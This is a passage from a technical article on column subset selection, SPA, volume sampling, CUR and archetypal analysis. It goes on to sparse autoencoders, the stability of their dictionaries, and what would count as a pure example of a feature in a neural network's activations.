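| Objective | Low error | Low error | Columns close to those of $W$ |
| Assumption about $X$ | None | None | Pure columns exist |
| Claim | The selection approximates the data | The selection approximates the data | The selection is the true components |

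The natural baseline for the first two is $X_r$, the truncated SVD, because no matrix of rank $r$ has a lower error. Selected columns, however, are easier to interpret than singular vectors. *Efficient volume sampling for row/column subset selection* (Deshpande and Rademacher, 2010) gives the example of biologists who want to find a few genes responsible for a disease. A singular vector would combine a large number of genes.

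Even when pure columns exist, the selection with the lowest error may not recover them. If only one column is selected from $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and their midpoint $(0.5, 0.5)$, either pure column leaves a squared error of 1.25, while the midpoint leaves 1, the error of the best rank-1 approximation. Column subset selection therefore selects the mixture, whereas SPA picks a pure column. With two selections, every pair has zero error, so the objective does not favor the pure pair.

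### SPA as a search for volume

Volume does distinguish between these pairs. The volume of a set of columns is that of the parallelepiped they span, or the area of the parallelogram if there are two. It is 1 for the pure pair and 0.5 for each of the other two. It equals the length of the first column times the length of the second after projecting out the first, and so on. SPA compares these same lengths, so in each round it selects the column that increases the volume most. Gillis and Vavasis therefore argue that SPA still makes sense without separability, but they are less sure that the linear programs would return anything meaningful.

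With pure columns and no noise, the largest volume identifies the components. If $H_S$ contains the weights of the selected columns, their volume is $\text{vol}(W)\,|\det H_S|$. When the weights of each column sum to at most one,

$$|\det H_S| \;\le\; \prod_{j \in S} \|h_j\|_2 \;\le\; \prod_{j \in S} \sum_i h_{ij} \;\le\; 1.$$

All three inequalities are equalities only if each selected column equals one component and no component is selected twice. When the data contain such columns, SPA finds them and so solves the volume problem exactly.

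Choosing the columns with the largest volume is NP-hard on general matrices, as Civril and Magdon-Ismail proved. The argument starts with $3M$ objects and a list of triples of them. Each triple becomes a column with the entry $1/\sqrt3$ in the rows of its three objects and zeros elsewhere. Every column has length one, so $M$ columns have volume 1 exactly when they are orthogonal, meaning that their triples cover every object exactly once. Deciding whether such a cover exists is NP-complete. If there is none, any $M$ triples include two that overlap, and the volume is at most $\sqrt8/3 \approx 0.943$. Even getting within 5 percent of the largest volume is therefore NP-hard. Ipsen and Saibaba (2025), in *Many (most?) column subset selection criteria are NP hard*, use the same kind of argument for several other criteria, including the condition number. Minimising the column subset selection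 error is also NP-hard.

In *Exponential Inapproximability of Selecting a Maximum Volume Sub-matrix* (2010), Civril and Magdon-Ismail compare the greedy method with what any polynomial-time algorithm could achieve:

- Greedy selection always reaches at least $1/r!$ of the largest volume. For ten columns, that is one part in 3.6 million.
- On some matrices it reaches only about $1/2^{r-1}$, or one part in 512 for ten columns. Civril and Magdon-Ismail conjectured that it never does worse.
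- Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fraction of $2^{-cr}$ when $r$ is a certain fixed share of $n$, for some constant $c > 0$.

Gillis and Vavasis describe the greedy ratio as within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, but that factor is in the exponent, since $r!$ grows roughly like $2^{r\log_2 r}$. The hardness result does not specify $c$, so it cannot be used to calculate a bound for ten columns.

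### From volume to error

A large volume does not in itself guarantee a low error. For pivoted QR, which makes the same choices as SPA, Belhadji, Bardenet and Chainais (2018), in *A determinantal point process for column subset selection*, list the bound

$$\|X - CC^+X\|_2 \;\le\; 2^r\sqrt{n-r}\;\sigma_{r+1}(X).$$

Here the error is the largest singular value of the difference, and $\sigma_{r+1}(X)$ is the lowest error any matrix of rank $r$ can have. For ten columns selected from 1,000, the bound is about 32,000 times that lowest error.

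Kahan matrices show that the exponential factor is not just an artefact of the proof. Let $c$ and $s$ be positive with $c^2 + s^2 = 1$, and let column $j$ have the entry $-c\,s^{i-1}$ in each row $i < j$, the entry $s^{j-1}$ in row $j$, and zeros below. All columns have length one, and the remaining ones stay equal in length after every projection, so a tiny rescaling makes SPA select them in order. With eleven columns and $c = 0.9$, SPA selects the first ten and leaves an error of 0.00025. Selecting the last ten would make the error about 300 times smaller. As $c$ approaches 1, this ratio approaches 512, which is $2^{r-1}$ for $r = 10$. But both errors are tiny compared with the columns, so the ratio would hardly matter in most applications.

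A greedy selection can be repaired by exchanging columns. *Subset selection for matrices by column exchange* (2026) studies algorithms that swap one column at a time until no swap increases the volume by more than a chosen factor $f$. The search is local, like N-FINDR's, so it avoids solving the NP-hard problem. When it stops with $r$ selected columns, the exponential factor in the error bound becomes $\sqrt{1 + f^2r(n-r)}$, by a theorem of Pan that Civril and Magdon-Ismail cite. With $f = 2$, selecting 10 columns out of 1,000 gives an error at most 199 times the best.

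### Sampling by volume

Deshpande, Rademacher and colleagues introduced volume sampling in *Matrix Approximation and Projective Clustering via Volume Sampling* (2006). Instead of looking for the largest volume, it draws a set $S$ of $r$ columns with probability proportional to its squared volume. Deshpande and colleagues state their results for rows, but transposing the matrix gives the same results for columns. The expected squared error satisfies

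$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X - CC^+X\|_F^2 \;\le\; (r+1)\,\|X - X_r\|_F^2 .$$

For ten columns, the squared error averages at most 11 times the best, so the typical error is at most about 3.3 times the best.

The proof is short. Let $e_k$ be the sum of the squared volumes of all sets of $k$ columns. Multiplying the squared volume of $S$ by the squared residual of another column gives the squared volume of the two together. Summing over all sets $S$ and all other columns counts every set of $r+1$ columns $r+1$ times, so the expected squared error is $(r+1)\,e_{r+1}/e_r$. A standard identity says that $e_k$ is also the sum of all products of $k$ different squared singular values. In any product of $r+1$ of them, the smallest is one of $\sigma_{r+1}^2, \sigma_{r+2}^2, \dots$, which gives

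$$e_{r+1} \;\le\; e_r \sum_{i>r}\sigma_i^2 \;=\; e_r\,\|X - X_r\|_F^2 .$$

In the three-column example with one selection, each pure column has probability 0.4 and the midpoint has probability 0.2. The expected squared error is 1.2, below the bound of 2. But for some matrices, every set of $r$ columns has a squared error arbitrarily close to $r+1$ times the best, so no selection rule can guarantee a smaller factor.

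Deshpande and Rademacher showed how to draw such a set exactly in polynomial time, even though finding the set with the largest volume is NP-hard. They also gave a deterministic version that always achieves the factor $r+1$ for the squared error.

Volume sampling is much less suited to finding components. When it selects two columns in the three-column example, it draws the pure pair two thirds of the time. If the data contain 100 copies of the midpoint, the pure pair has a squared volume of 1, while the 200 pairs of a pure column and a midpoint have 0.25 each, so the chance of drawing the pure pair falls to 1 in 51. The error is still zero in every draw, because any pair with positive volume spans the plane.

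### Leverage scores and CUR

CUR algorithms often use leverage scores, which measure how much a column contributes to the leading singular vectors. If $v_{ij}$ is the entry of the $i$-th right singular vector for column $j$, the leverage score of that column for rank $r$ is

$$\ell_j = \sum_{i=1}^r v_{ij}^2 .$$

This score is the squared length of the column after the whitening step described earlier for SPA. The scores sum to $r$, so dividing them by $r$ gives probabilities. *Make the most of what you have* (2025) describes the CUR algorithm of Mahoney and Drineas, which draws columns independently with these probabilities, draws rows the same way using the left singular vectors, and then computes $U$.

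Sampling by column length favours long columns even if they all point in the same direction. Drineas, Mahoney and Muthukrishnan (2007), in *Relative-Error CUR Matrix Decompositions*, use leverage scores to separate information about the subspace from the magnitude of the data. This gave the first polynomial-time CUR algorithms whose error is provably within a chosen factor of the best, with high probability.

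The price is a larger selection. One theorem that Belhadji and colleagues quote guarantees a squared error within a factor of $1+\eta$ of the best, with probability $1-p$, from

$$\frac{4000\,r^2}{\eta^2}\,\log\frac1p$$

independent draws. For $r = 10$, $\eta = 0.5$ and $p = 0.1$, that is 3.7 million draws, more than most matrices have columns. *Improving CUR Matrix Decomposition and the Nyström Approximation via Adaptive Sampling* (2013) gives the order of a better bound as $r\log r/\eta^2$ columns and $r\log^2 r/\eta^4$ rows. Without the unknown constants, this is about 92 columns and 850 rows in the same example. Such a selection can approximate the data very well, but it is not a list of ten components.

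Leverage scores can also be unstable. *Lecture Notes on Randomized Linear Algebra* (2016) warns that they can change completely if $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_{r+1}$ are almost equal. Suppose three orthogonal columns have lengths 2, 1 and 0.999. For $r = 2$, their scores are 1, 1 and 0. If noise lengthens the third column to 1.001, the scores become 1, 0 and 1.

Independent draws can also select several near-copies of the same column. Belhadji and colleagues avoid this with a determinantal point process, a random selection that favours columns pointing in different directions. The process in effect applies volume sampling to the whitened data, and has better error bounds than ordinary volume sampling when a few columns have most of the leverage.

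### A perfect fit without a single component

Suppose a collection covers sport, politics and science, and each topic has one word of its own, so that the true components are the three unit vectors. Every document mixes all three topics:

| Document | Sport | Politics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| E | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
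| F | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

SPA selects A, B and C. They fit all the data exactly with nonnegative weights, since D, E and F are the midpoints between them. But A is only 60 percent sport and lies 25 degrees from the true sport component. The weights are also wrong, because D is represented as half A and half B, with nothing from C. If C is read as the science topic, D appears to contain no science, although its true share is 20 percent.

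If coefficients can be negative, D, E and F also fit all the data exactly. For instance, $A = D + E - F$. Column subset selection therefore does not favor either selection, even though D, E and F are further from the components. Requiring nonnegative coefficients rules out D, E and F, because their best nonnegative combination misses A by 0.24, more than a third of A's length.

Volume also favours A, B and C, with 0.16 compared with 0.04 for D, E and F. The true components have a volume of 1, but anyone who has only the matrix doesn't know this, and so can't use the gap between 0.16 and 1 to detect that the selected documents are mixtures. The matrix would be exactly the same if A, B and C were themselves the real topics.

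As with hyperspectral images, a small residual shows only that the selected columns span or enclose the data. Vu Thanh likewise distinguishes factorizations that minimise the distance to the data from those that make the underlying factors unique.

### Pure rows and pure columns together

Some matrices do contain evidence that the selected columns are the components. Suppose a factorization with $r$ components has a pure row and a pure column for each one. Let $I$ be the set of pure rows and $J$ the set of pure columns, in matching order. The submatrix $X(I,J)$ where they meet is then diagonal, because a word used only in one topic cannot occur in a document about another. The factorization becomes a CUR decomposition with a nonnegative diagonal matrix in the middle:

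$$X = X(:,J)\;X(I,J)^{-1}\;X(I,:).$$

In the first section's word-count example, the rows for "goal" and "vote" meet the two pure documents in a diagonal block with the entries 8 and 12. Therefore

$$\begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 & 8 & 16 \\ 0 & 12 & 6 & 6 \\ 2 & 8 & 6 & 8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 0 & 12 \\ 2 & 8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac18 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac1{12} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 & 8 & 16 \\ 0 & 12 & 6 & 6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

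The converse also holds. If a nonnegative matrix of rank $r$ contains an $r \times r$ submatrix, with rows $I$ and columns $J$, that is diagonal after reordering and has positive diagonal entries, then every nonnegative factorization with $r$ components has these pure rows and columns. Let $A$ be the part of $W$ in the rows $I$ and $B$ the part of $H$ in the columns $J$. Their product $AB$ is the diagonal block $D$, so $A^{-1} = BD^{-1}$ is nonnegative. A nonnegative matrix has a nonnegative inverse only if each row and column contains exactly one positive entry. The same is true of $B$, so the selected rows and columns are pure.

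The diagonal block rules out every other nonnegative factorization with $r$ components, by the uniqueness result in the first section, which a low residual cannot do. The matrix of documents A to F has no such block because it has no zeros. In noisy data, the rank is usually larger than $r$ and the zeros are only approximate, so the exact argument does not apply.

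## How do archetypes differ from pure data points?

If every document mixes several topics, no selection of documents can return the topics themselves. Cutler and Breiman (1994), in *Archetypal Analysis*, use blends of data columns instead of single columns. In their method, each data column is approximately a weighted average of a few archetypes, and each archetype is a weighted average of data columns. The problem is

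$$\min_{B,\,H}\; \|X - XBH\|_F^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad B, H \ge 0 \;\text{ and all columns of } B \text{ and } H \text{ sum to one.}$$

The archetypes are the columns of $W = XB$, so column $k$ of $B$ contains the weights that combine the data columns into archetype $k$. Separable NMF is the special case in which each archetype is built from a single data column. If the data are nonnegative, so are the archetypes, as *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) points out. But the method also works for data with negative entries.

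The problem is convex in $B$ for a fixed $H$ and in $H$ for a fixed $B$, but not in both together. Cutler and Breiman therefore alternate between the two:

1. Start with $r$ data columns chosen at random as archetypes.
2. For each data column, find the nearest point in the convex hull of the archetypes. This gives $H$.
3. Update the archetypes one at a time. For archetype $k$, compute where it would have to be to fit column $j$ perfectly, with everything else fixed:
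$$v_j = \frac{1}{h_{kj}}\Big(x_j - \sum_{l \ne k} h_{lj}\,w_l\Big).$$
Average these positions with weights $h_{kj}^2$, and move the archetype to the point in the data's convex hull nearest to this average.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error hardly falls.

The error never increases, but the algorithm can stop at a local minimum. Cutler and Breiman ran it from 500 random starts on measurements of 200 soldiers' heads. With two archetypes, every start reached the best solution, but with five, 73 percent ended in a local minimum. *Archetypal analysis for machine learning and data mining* (Mørup and Hansen, 2012) presents a faster algorithm and a better way to choose the start. Adding an archetype can also change the existing ones, whereas SPA keeps its earlier selections.

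If the data are exactly separable and their weights sum to one, the best archetypes are the true components, which fit the data with zero error. Any $r$ archetypes with zero error must have a convex hull that contains all the data and lies inside the data's hull, so the two hulls are equal and have the same corners.

### A triangle without its corners

Suppose again that sport, politics and science each have one word of their own, so that the true components are the three unit vectors. A collection contains six documents, each with 80 percent of one topic and 20 percent of another. They are the corners of a triangle with its tips cut off. The best three archetypes are the midpoints of the cut edges:

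$$(0.8, 0.1, 0.1), \qquad (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), \qquad (0.1, 0.1, 0.8).$$

Each archetype is an equal mix of two documents, whereas SPA has to return three of the six documents themselves. The table gives the total squared error in reproducing all six documents with weights that sum to one.

| | Estimate for sport | Distance from true sport | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 0.28 | 0.16 |
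| Archetypal analysis | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| True components | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The archetypes fit better than the selected documents do and are slightly closer to the topics, but they still have to stay inside the hull. In step 3, the average position for the sport archetype is about $(0.86, 0.07, 0.07)$, which is outside the hull, so the algorithm moves the archetype back to $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$.

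Cutler and Breiman proved that, for two or more archetypes, a best solution always exists on the boundary of the data's convex hull. The boundary includes edges as well as corners, so archetypes need not be data columns. Like the corner-seeking methods, archetypal analysis is sensitive to outliers.

### Letting components leave the data

Javadi and Montanari (2017), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization via Archetypal Analysis*, let the components leave the hull at a price. Let $d(A, B)^2$ be the sum of the squared distances from the columns of $A$ to the convex hull of the columns of $B$. Their estimator solves

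$$\min_W\; d(X, W)^2 + \lambda\, d(W, X)^2.$$

The first term measures how far the data lie outside the components' hull, and the second measures how far the components lie outside the data's hull. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the problem becomes archetypal analysis. With $\lambda = 0$, every triangle that encloses the data is equally good. As $\lambda$ approaches zero from above, the estimate approaches the enclosing triangle whose corners are closest to the data.

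For the six documents, consider triangles with corners of the form $(t, \tfrac{1-t}{2}, \tfrac{1-t}{2})$. The objective is then $2.25(1-t)^2 + 4.5\lambda(t-0.8)^2$ for $t$ between 0.8 and 1, and the best value is

$$t = \frac{1 + 1.6\,\lambda}{1 + 2\lambda}.$$

This is 0.87 for $\lambda = 1$, 0.97 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.996 for $\lambda = 0.01$, so a small penalty almost recovers the topics even though no document is more than 80 percent pure.

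The method works here because the true triangle is the closest one that encloses the data. That stops being true if the documents are too mixed. If the smaller share in each document is $L$ instead of 0.2, the true corners are $L\sqrt{1.5}$ away from the data. The upside-down triangle formed by extending the cut edges also encloses the data, and its corners are $(1-2L)\sqrt{1.5}$ away. The two triangles are equally close at $L = \tfrac13$, and the upside-down one is closer for larger $L$. At $L = 0.4$, the estimator approaches $(0.6, 0.6, -0.2)$ and its two counterparts. Requiring nonnegative components would rule out this triangle, but it would not necessarily help if the true components had only positive entries, as many spectra do.

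Javadi and Montanari measure how clearly the true components win by a number $\alpha$. If $X_0$ is the clean data, then every $W'$ with $r$ columns whose hull contains $X_0$ must satisfy

$$d(W', X_0) \;\ge\; d(W, X_0) + \alpha\,\big[\,d(W', W) + d(W, W')\,\big].$$

Separable data have $\alpha = 1$, the highest possible value. For the cut triangle, comparing the true triangle with the upside-down one shows that $\alpha$ is at most $(1-3L)/(1-L)$, which is 0.5 when $L = 0.2$.

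The robustness theorem covers a version of the estimator that minimises $d(W, X)$ while keeping every data column within $\varepsilon$ of the components' hull. Let $\mu$ be the radius of the largest $(r-1)$-dimensional ball that fits inside the hull of the clean data, and let $\kappa$ be the usual condition number of $W$. If

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\alpha\mu}{30\,r\sqrt r}, \qquad\text{the error is at most}\qquad \frac{120\,r^2\sqrt r}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\sigma_1(W)}{\mu}\cdot\max\!\left(1, \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt r}\right)\varepsilon.$$

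The error is the square root of the sum of squared distances from the true components to their nearest estimates. For the six documents, $\mu = 0.41$, so the bound is at least 9,200 times the noise. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would require noise below about 0.00001. The theorem is still valuable because it does not need pure columns, but it assumes that one can find the global minimum. Javadi and Montanari's algorithms are guaranteed only to reach a stationary point, and they leave finding conditions for a polynomial-time solution as an open problem.

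They tested the penalised estimator on 250 simulated mixtures of the infrared spectra of caffeine, sucrose, lactose and trioctanoin, with at least two substances in every mixture. A separable method was inaccurate, as expected. Conventional NMF fitted the mixtures very well but also returned inaccurate spectra, because the true spectra are positive everywhere and nonnegativity does not determine them. The penalised estimator recovered the spectra accurately, and its error went to zero as the noise did. However, in the noisy examples they show, they chose $\lambda$ to approximately minimise the distance from the true spectra, which a user would not know. How to choose $\lambda$ from the data is another open problem.

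### Why examples help, and what they leave open

Archetypes inside the hull have a practical advantage over components outside it because each can be shown as an example or a blend of examples. Cutler and Breiman's head measurements came from a project to design face masks for the Swiss Army. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, produced patterns with a negative distance between two points on the head. The archetypes were plausible extreme heads, and the 200 real heads were approximately mixtures of them.

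In Cutler and Breiman's analysis of 330 days of air pollution in Los Angeles, one of three archetypes was easy to recognise as a hot summer day, with ozone in the 92nd percentile. They found the other two harder to interpret, although all three were built in the same way.

An archetype that resembles real examples may still be a mixture. In the cut triangle, a reader could see that the two documents behind $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ are both mainly about sport and reasonably label the archetype "sport". The documents would not show that 20 percent of the archetype belongs to other topics. Different sets of examples can also produce the same archetype, as with the centre of the square earlier. An archetype that averages very different examples may resemble none of them.

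### Archetypal sparse autoencoders

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to neural networks. A layer of a network turns each input into a vector, called its activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions, called atoms, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. An encoder computes a weight for each atom, and most of the weights are zero. The TopK version keeps only the $k$ largest weights.

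Researchers hope each atom represents one feature of the input, but two SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds often learn different atoms. Inspecting examples does not solve this problem. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features can have plausible explanations without being reproducible across seeds.

Fel and colleagues try to make the dictionary more stable by tying it to the data. If the columns of $P$ are candidate points, the dictionary is

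$$D = PB + \Lambda,$$

where the columns of $B$ are nonnegative and sum to one, and each column of $\Lambda$ has length at most $\delta$. With $\delta = 0$, every atom is a convex combination of candidates. The relaxed version allows a small departure from their hull. Unlike in classical archetypal analysis, the weights that rebuild an activation need not sum to one, and most of them are zero.

The training data come from about 1.28 million images and yield 250 million activations per pass. Using all the activations as candidates would take too much computation, and listing the extreme points of their hull is impractical, so Fel and colleagues group them into 32,000 clusters and use the cluster averages, or centroids. Since the centroids are averages, their hull is smaller than that of the activations, but the relaxation makes up for some of the loss.

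To measure stability, they match the atoms of two trained dictionaries one to one and average the cosines of the angles between partners. Identical dictionaries score 1. They also compute how far atoms are from the data, as one minus the average cosine between an atom and its closest activation. Separable NMF would score exactly 0 here, because its components are data points. These are the results for 2,000 atoms on DINOv2, a large vision model:

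| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Distance from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.551 |
| SAE with a penalty on the weights | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.451 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.087 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.060 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE is almost as accurate as the TopK SAE and nearly as stable as convex NMF, which also builds its components from data. Fel and colleagues interpret a stability of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half of the concepts survive a new run. But stability is an average, so it would also be about 0.5 if every atom had a partner at an angle of 60 degrees.

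Another test used collages of four objects each, drawn from sets of 9 to 20 objects, to check whether a single atom's weight showed if a given object was present. On DINOv2, accuracy was 94.8 percent for the archetypal SAE and 81.4 percent for the TopK SAE. With 20 objects, always answering "absent" would be right 80 percent of the time. No collage shows an object alone, so this success does not depend on pure examples. If activations mix linearly and all objects are equally common, the average activation of all collages with a ruby lies on the line from the overall mean to the activation of a pure ruby. With 20 objects, it is 21 percent of the way along. A blend of impure examples can therefore lie in exactly the same direction from the mean as a pure example.

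The same geometry limits how much the constraint can improve stability. Fel and colleagues report standardising the activations, which moves their mean to the origin. The origin is then a weighted average of all the centroids, with every weight positive, so it lies in the interior of their hull within the space they span. The hull therefore contains a short enough vector in every direction of that space, and a large weight can compensate for a short atom. The constraint limits how long an atom can be but doesn't rule out any direction in that space, and the stability score compares only directions.

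Their theoretical bound on the difference between two dictionaries trained on the same data does not show stability either, because it is at least as large as the greatest possible distance between dictionaries in the hull.

### Does the stability come from the starting point?

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute the stability to the way training starts. In the published implementation, $B$ starts as an identity matrix and $\Lambda$ as zero, so the initial atoms are the first centroids on the list. Because all runs use the same centroids, two archetypal SAEs start with identical dictionaries and differ only in their encoders, whereas two ordinary SAEs start with different random dictionaries.

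To separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point, Brzozowski and Chung initialized the dictionary of an ordinary TopK SAE with the same centroids. They used DINOv2 activations for rabbit images, following a demonstration notebook by Fel and colleagues, and activations from the sixth layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The distance in the table is one minus the stability score, so lower is better.

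| Method | Distance, DINOv2 | Variance explained | Distance, Pythia | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK SAE, centroid start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The ordinary SAE with the shared start is much more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructs the activations better. Disabling the constraint in the archetypal SAE gave the same numbers as the last row, but this is not independent evidence because the two models then perform the same computation.

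When runs share a starting point, it is impossible to tell whether the data lead them to the same dictionary. Brzozowski and Chung therefore also tracked the distance between two dictionaries during training on Pythia, comparing each atom with its nearest neighbour in the other run. When archetypal SAEs started from different random blends and residuals, the distance fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens. For ordinary SAEs with random starts, it fell to about 0.17. For archetypal SAEs with a shared start, it stayed at zero. The 0.170 in the table is consistent with this zero because it comes from a different training run and requires one-to-one matches.

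Their second objection is that the cosine can make unrelated atoms look alike when activations share a large mean. The vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting their mean, $(10, 0)$, they point in opposite directions. Before centring, the average cosine between two centroids was 0.298 for DINOv2 and 0.362 for Pythia; afterwards, both were close to zero. Standardisation would remove this effect, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or software library. This casts doubt on the published stability scores, though it does not establish how Fel and colleagues processed the data for their large experiments. The results in the table above use centred activations, so this objection does not affect them.

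There is strong evidence that a shared start can produce the reported stability, but it is less clear that the archetypal constraint never helps. Brzozowski and Chung tested archetypal SAEs with independent starts on only one layer of a language model, without varying the settings, while the original claim was about vision models. If their random blends spread the weight over all 4,096 centroids, they would have started close to the mean, which may have slowed training. Starting each run from a different random selection of centroids would be a fairer test.

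The runs in Brzozowski and Chung's table lasted 20 epochs, and longer training could also change the comparison. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found that, in a small network trained on arithmetic, the reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20, while agreement between dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs.

Brzozowski and Chung repeat their conclusion in *Aligned Training* (2026), where they improve stability by linking the encoder to the dictionary instead. Fel and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly.

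An earlier follow-up by Fel, Wang and colleagues, *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), proposes a different role for archetypes. Each attention head in a vision model outputs a convex combination of vectors, and the model adds the outputs of its heads. They therefore suggest that an activation is a sum of several mixtures, for example of animals, colours and textures. Each corner of such a data set is a sum of one archetype from each group, such as "rabbit", "brown" and "fluffy", so even an extreme activation need not represent "rabbit" alone.

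## What would count as a pure example of a feature in a neural network?

An activation that represented "rabbit" and nothing else would play the part that a pure pixel plays in a hyperspectral image. To say when an activation does this, one needs a model of how features combine. The usual one is

$$x = b + \sum_{k=1}^{r} h_k w_k, \qquad h_k \ge 0,$$

where $x$ is an activation with $m$ values, $w_k$ is the direction of feature $k$, and $b$ is a constant vector that is the same for every input. A feature is active when its weight $h_k$ is positive, and only a few features are active on any one input. Apart from $b$ and noise, this is $X = WH$ with sparse weights.

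Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) illustrate the model in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* with a language model that has to predict the word "burglary". At some layer, it must combine the features "muddy footprint" and "broken window" in a single activation. They require nonnegative weights because the opposite of a feature's direction would often represent a different or contradictory concept.

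The number of features $r$ can be larger than $m$. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "superposition" when feature directions overlap and a decoder can still recover each feature's value.

In this model, a pure example of feature $k$ is an input on which $h_k$ is positive and every other weight is zero. Its activation is $b + h_k w_k$.

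### Alone, or only strongest

Researchers often illustrate a feature with the inputs that activate it most, but these inputs need not be pure. Suppose a feature has a weight of 1 and 49 others have weights of 0.5, with all directions orthogonal and of length one. The feature is twice as strong as any other, but the activation (after subtracting $b$) points 74 degrees away from its direction. If the feature's weight rises to 5 and the others stay at 0.5, the angle is still 35 degrees, and it falls to 5 degrees only when the weight reaches 40.

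An SAE can also fail to identify which features are active. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple SAE whose encoder takes the inner product of the activation with each feature direction and replaces negative results with zero (ReLU). In one example, three directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane and have weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0, as if only the first feature were present. In another, two of the three directions are opposite and the true weights are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the wrong feature gets the largest weight.

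A better encoder would not always help. If the weights in the first example are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, the activation is exactly $0.4\,w_1$ because the three directions sum to zero, and a pure example with a weight of 0.4 has the same activation. Purity is therefore a property of the weights, and inferring it from the activation may require further assumptions, such as sparsity.

### How often a feature is alone

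Cui and colleagues assume that the features are independent and that each is active with the same probability $p$. If $s = rp$ features are active on average, the chance that an input is a pure example of a given feature is

$$p\,(1-p)^{r-1} \;\approx\; \frac{s}{r}\,e^{-s}.$$

With 10,000 features, this gives:

| Features active on average | Chance that an active feature is alone | Its pure examples per million inputs | Inputs per pure example |
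|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37 | 27,000 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 3.4 | 300,000 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.045 | 22 million |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 0.000004 | 250 billion |
| 50 | about $e^{-50}$ | about $10^{-18}$ | about $10^{24}$ |

If 5 features are active on average, about 4 million inputs are enough to have a 99 percent chance of including a pure example of each of the 10,000 features. The archetypal SAEs in the previous section were trained on 250 million activations. A dataset of that size would contain about 11 pure examples of each feature if 10 were active on average, but if 20 were active, only about one feature in a thousand would have a pure example.

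Pure examples are even harder to find for rare features. If 5 features are active per input on average, a feature that occurs once in a million inputs has one pure example in about 150 million inputs.

Nearly pure examples are more likely if most active features are weak. Suppose that 50 other features are active on average, but 45 of them each have only 1 percent of the weight of the feature of interest. The chance that none of the 5 stronger ones is active is $e^{-5}$, compared with $e^{-50}$ for all 50. If the 45 weak features have orthogonal directions, together they move the activation by about 7 percent of the length of the contribution from the feature of interest.

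### Features that occur together

Real features are not independent, so the average number of active features can be a poor guide to how often pure examples occur. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are simple, with one active feature on average, and that the rest average 50.5, so that the overall average is still 50. Each feature now has about one pure example per 2.7 million inputs, and nearly all of these examples are simple inputs. Conversely, if every image has an animal, a colour and a texture, no image is a pure example, even though each has only three active features.

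Some features are never active alone. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, gives the example of a "labrador" feature that is active only when "dog" is. With $b$ removed, the activations for other dogs lie along $w_{\text{dog}}$, and those for labradors are combinations of $w_{\text{dog}}$ and $w_{\text{labrador}}$. If the two features always have equal weights on labradors, a separable method would return $w_{\text{dog}}$ and $w_{\text{dog}} + w_{\text{labrador}}$, but not $w_{\text{labrador}}$ itself, however many images it had.

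SAEs have a similar tendency. In the idealised problem that Dorrell studies, an optimal dictionary cannot keep separate atoms for "dog" and "labrador" if "labrador" is active only when "dog" is. It can instead use one atom for labradors and another for all other dogs. A labrador then looks pure in the SAE's code, even if the network represents it with two features. Purity therefore depends on what counts as a component, as it does for the brick in a hyperspectral image.

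If one feature is always active at varying strength, no other feature has a pure example. If its strength were constant, it would be part of $b$. Quantities that can be positive or negative may cause this problem. Because weights are nonnegative, representing such a quantity takes two features with opposite directions, and one of them is active unless the quantity is exactly zero. The code of a TopK SAE can't be used to measure how often features are active alone, because it keeps $k$ weights for every input.

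### Why SPA would pick the busiest inputs

SPA might miss the pure examples even if every feature had some. It needs each input's weights to sum to at most one, and nothing in a network ensures this. If the feature directions are orthogonal unit vectors and all active weights are 1, a pure example has length 1, while an input with 50 active features has length 7.1. SPA picks the longest vector first, so it would start with the input that has the most active features.

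For nonnegative data, dividing each column by its sum solves this problem, but activations usually contain negative values. Take the features $(1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$ and their sum, $(2,0)$. The entries of the first feature sum to zero, so one cannot divide by their sum. Dividing each column by the sum of its absolute values gives $(0.5,-0.5)$, $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(1,0)$, and the mixture is the longest of the three.

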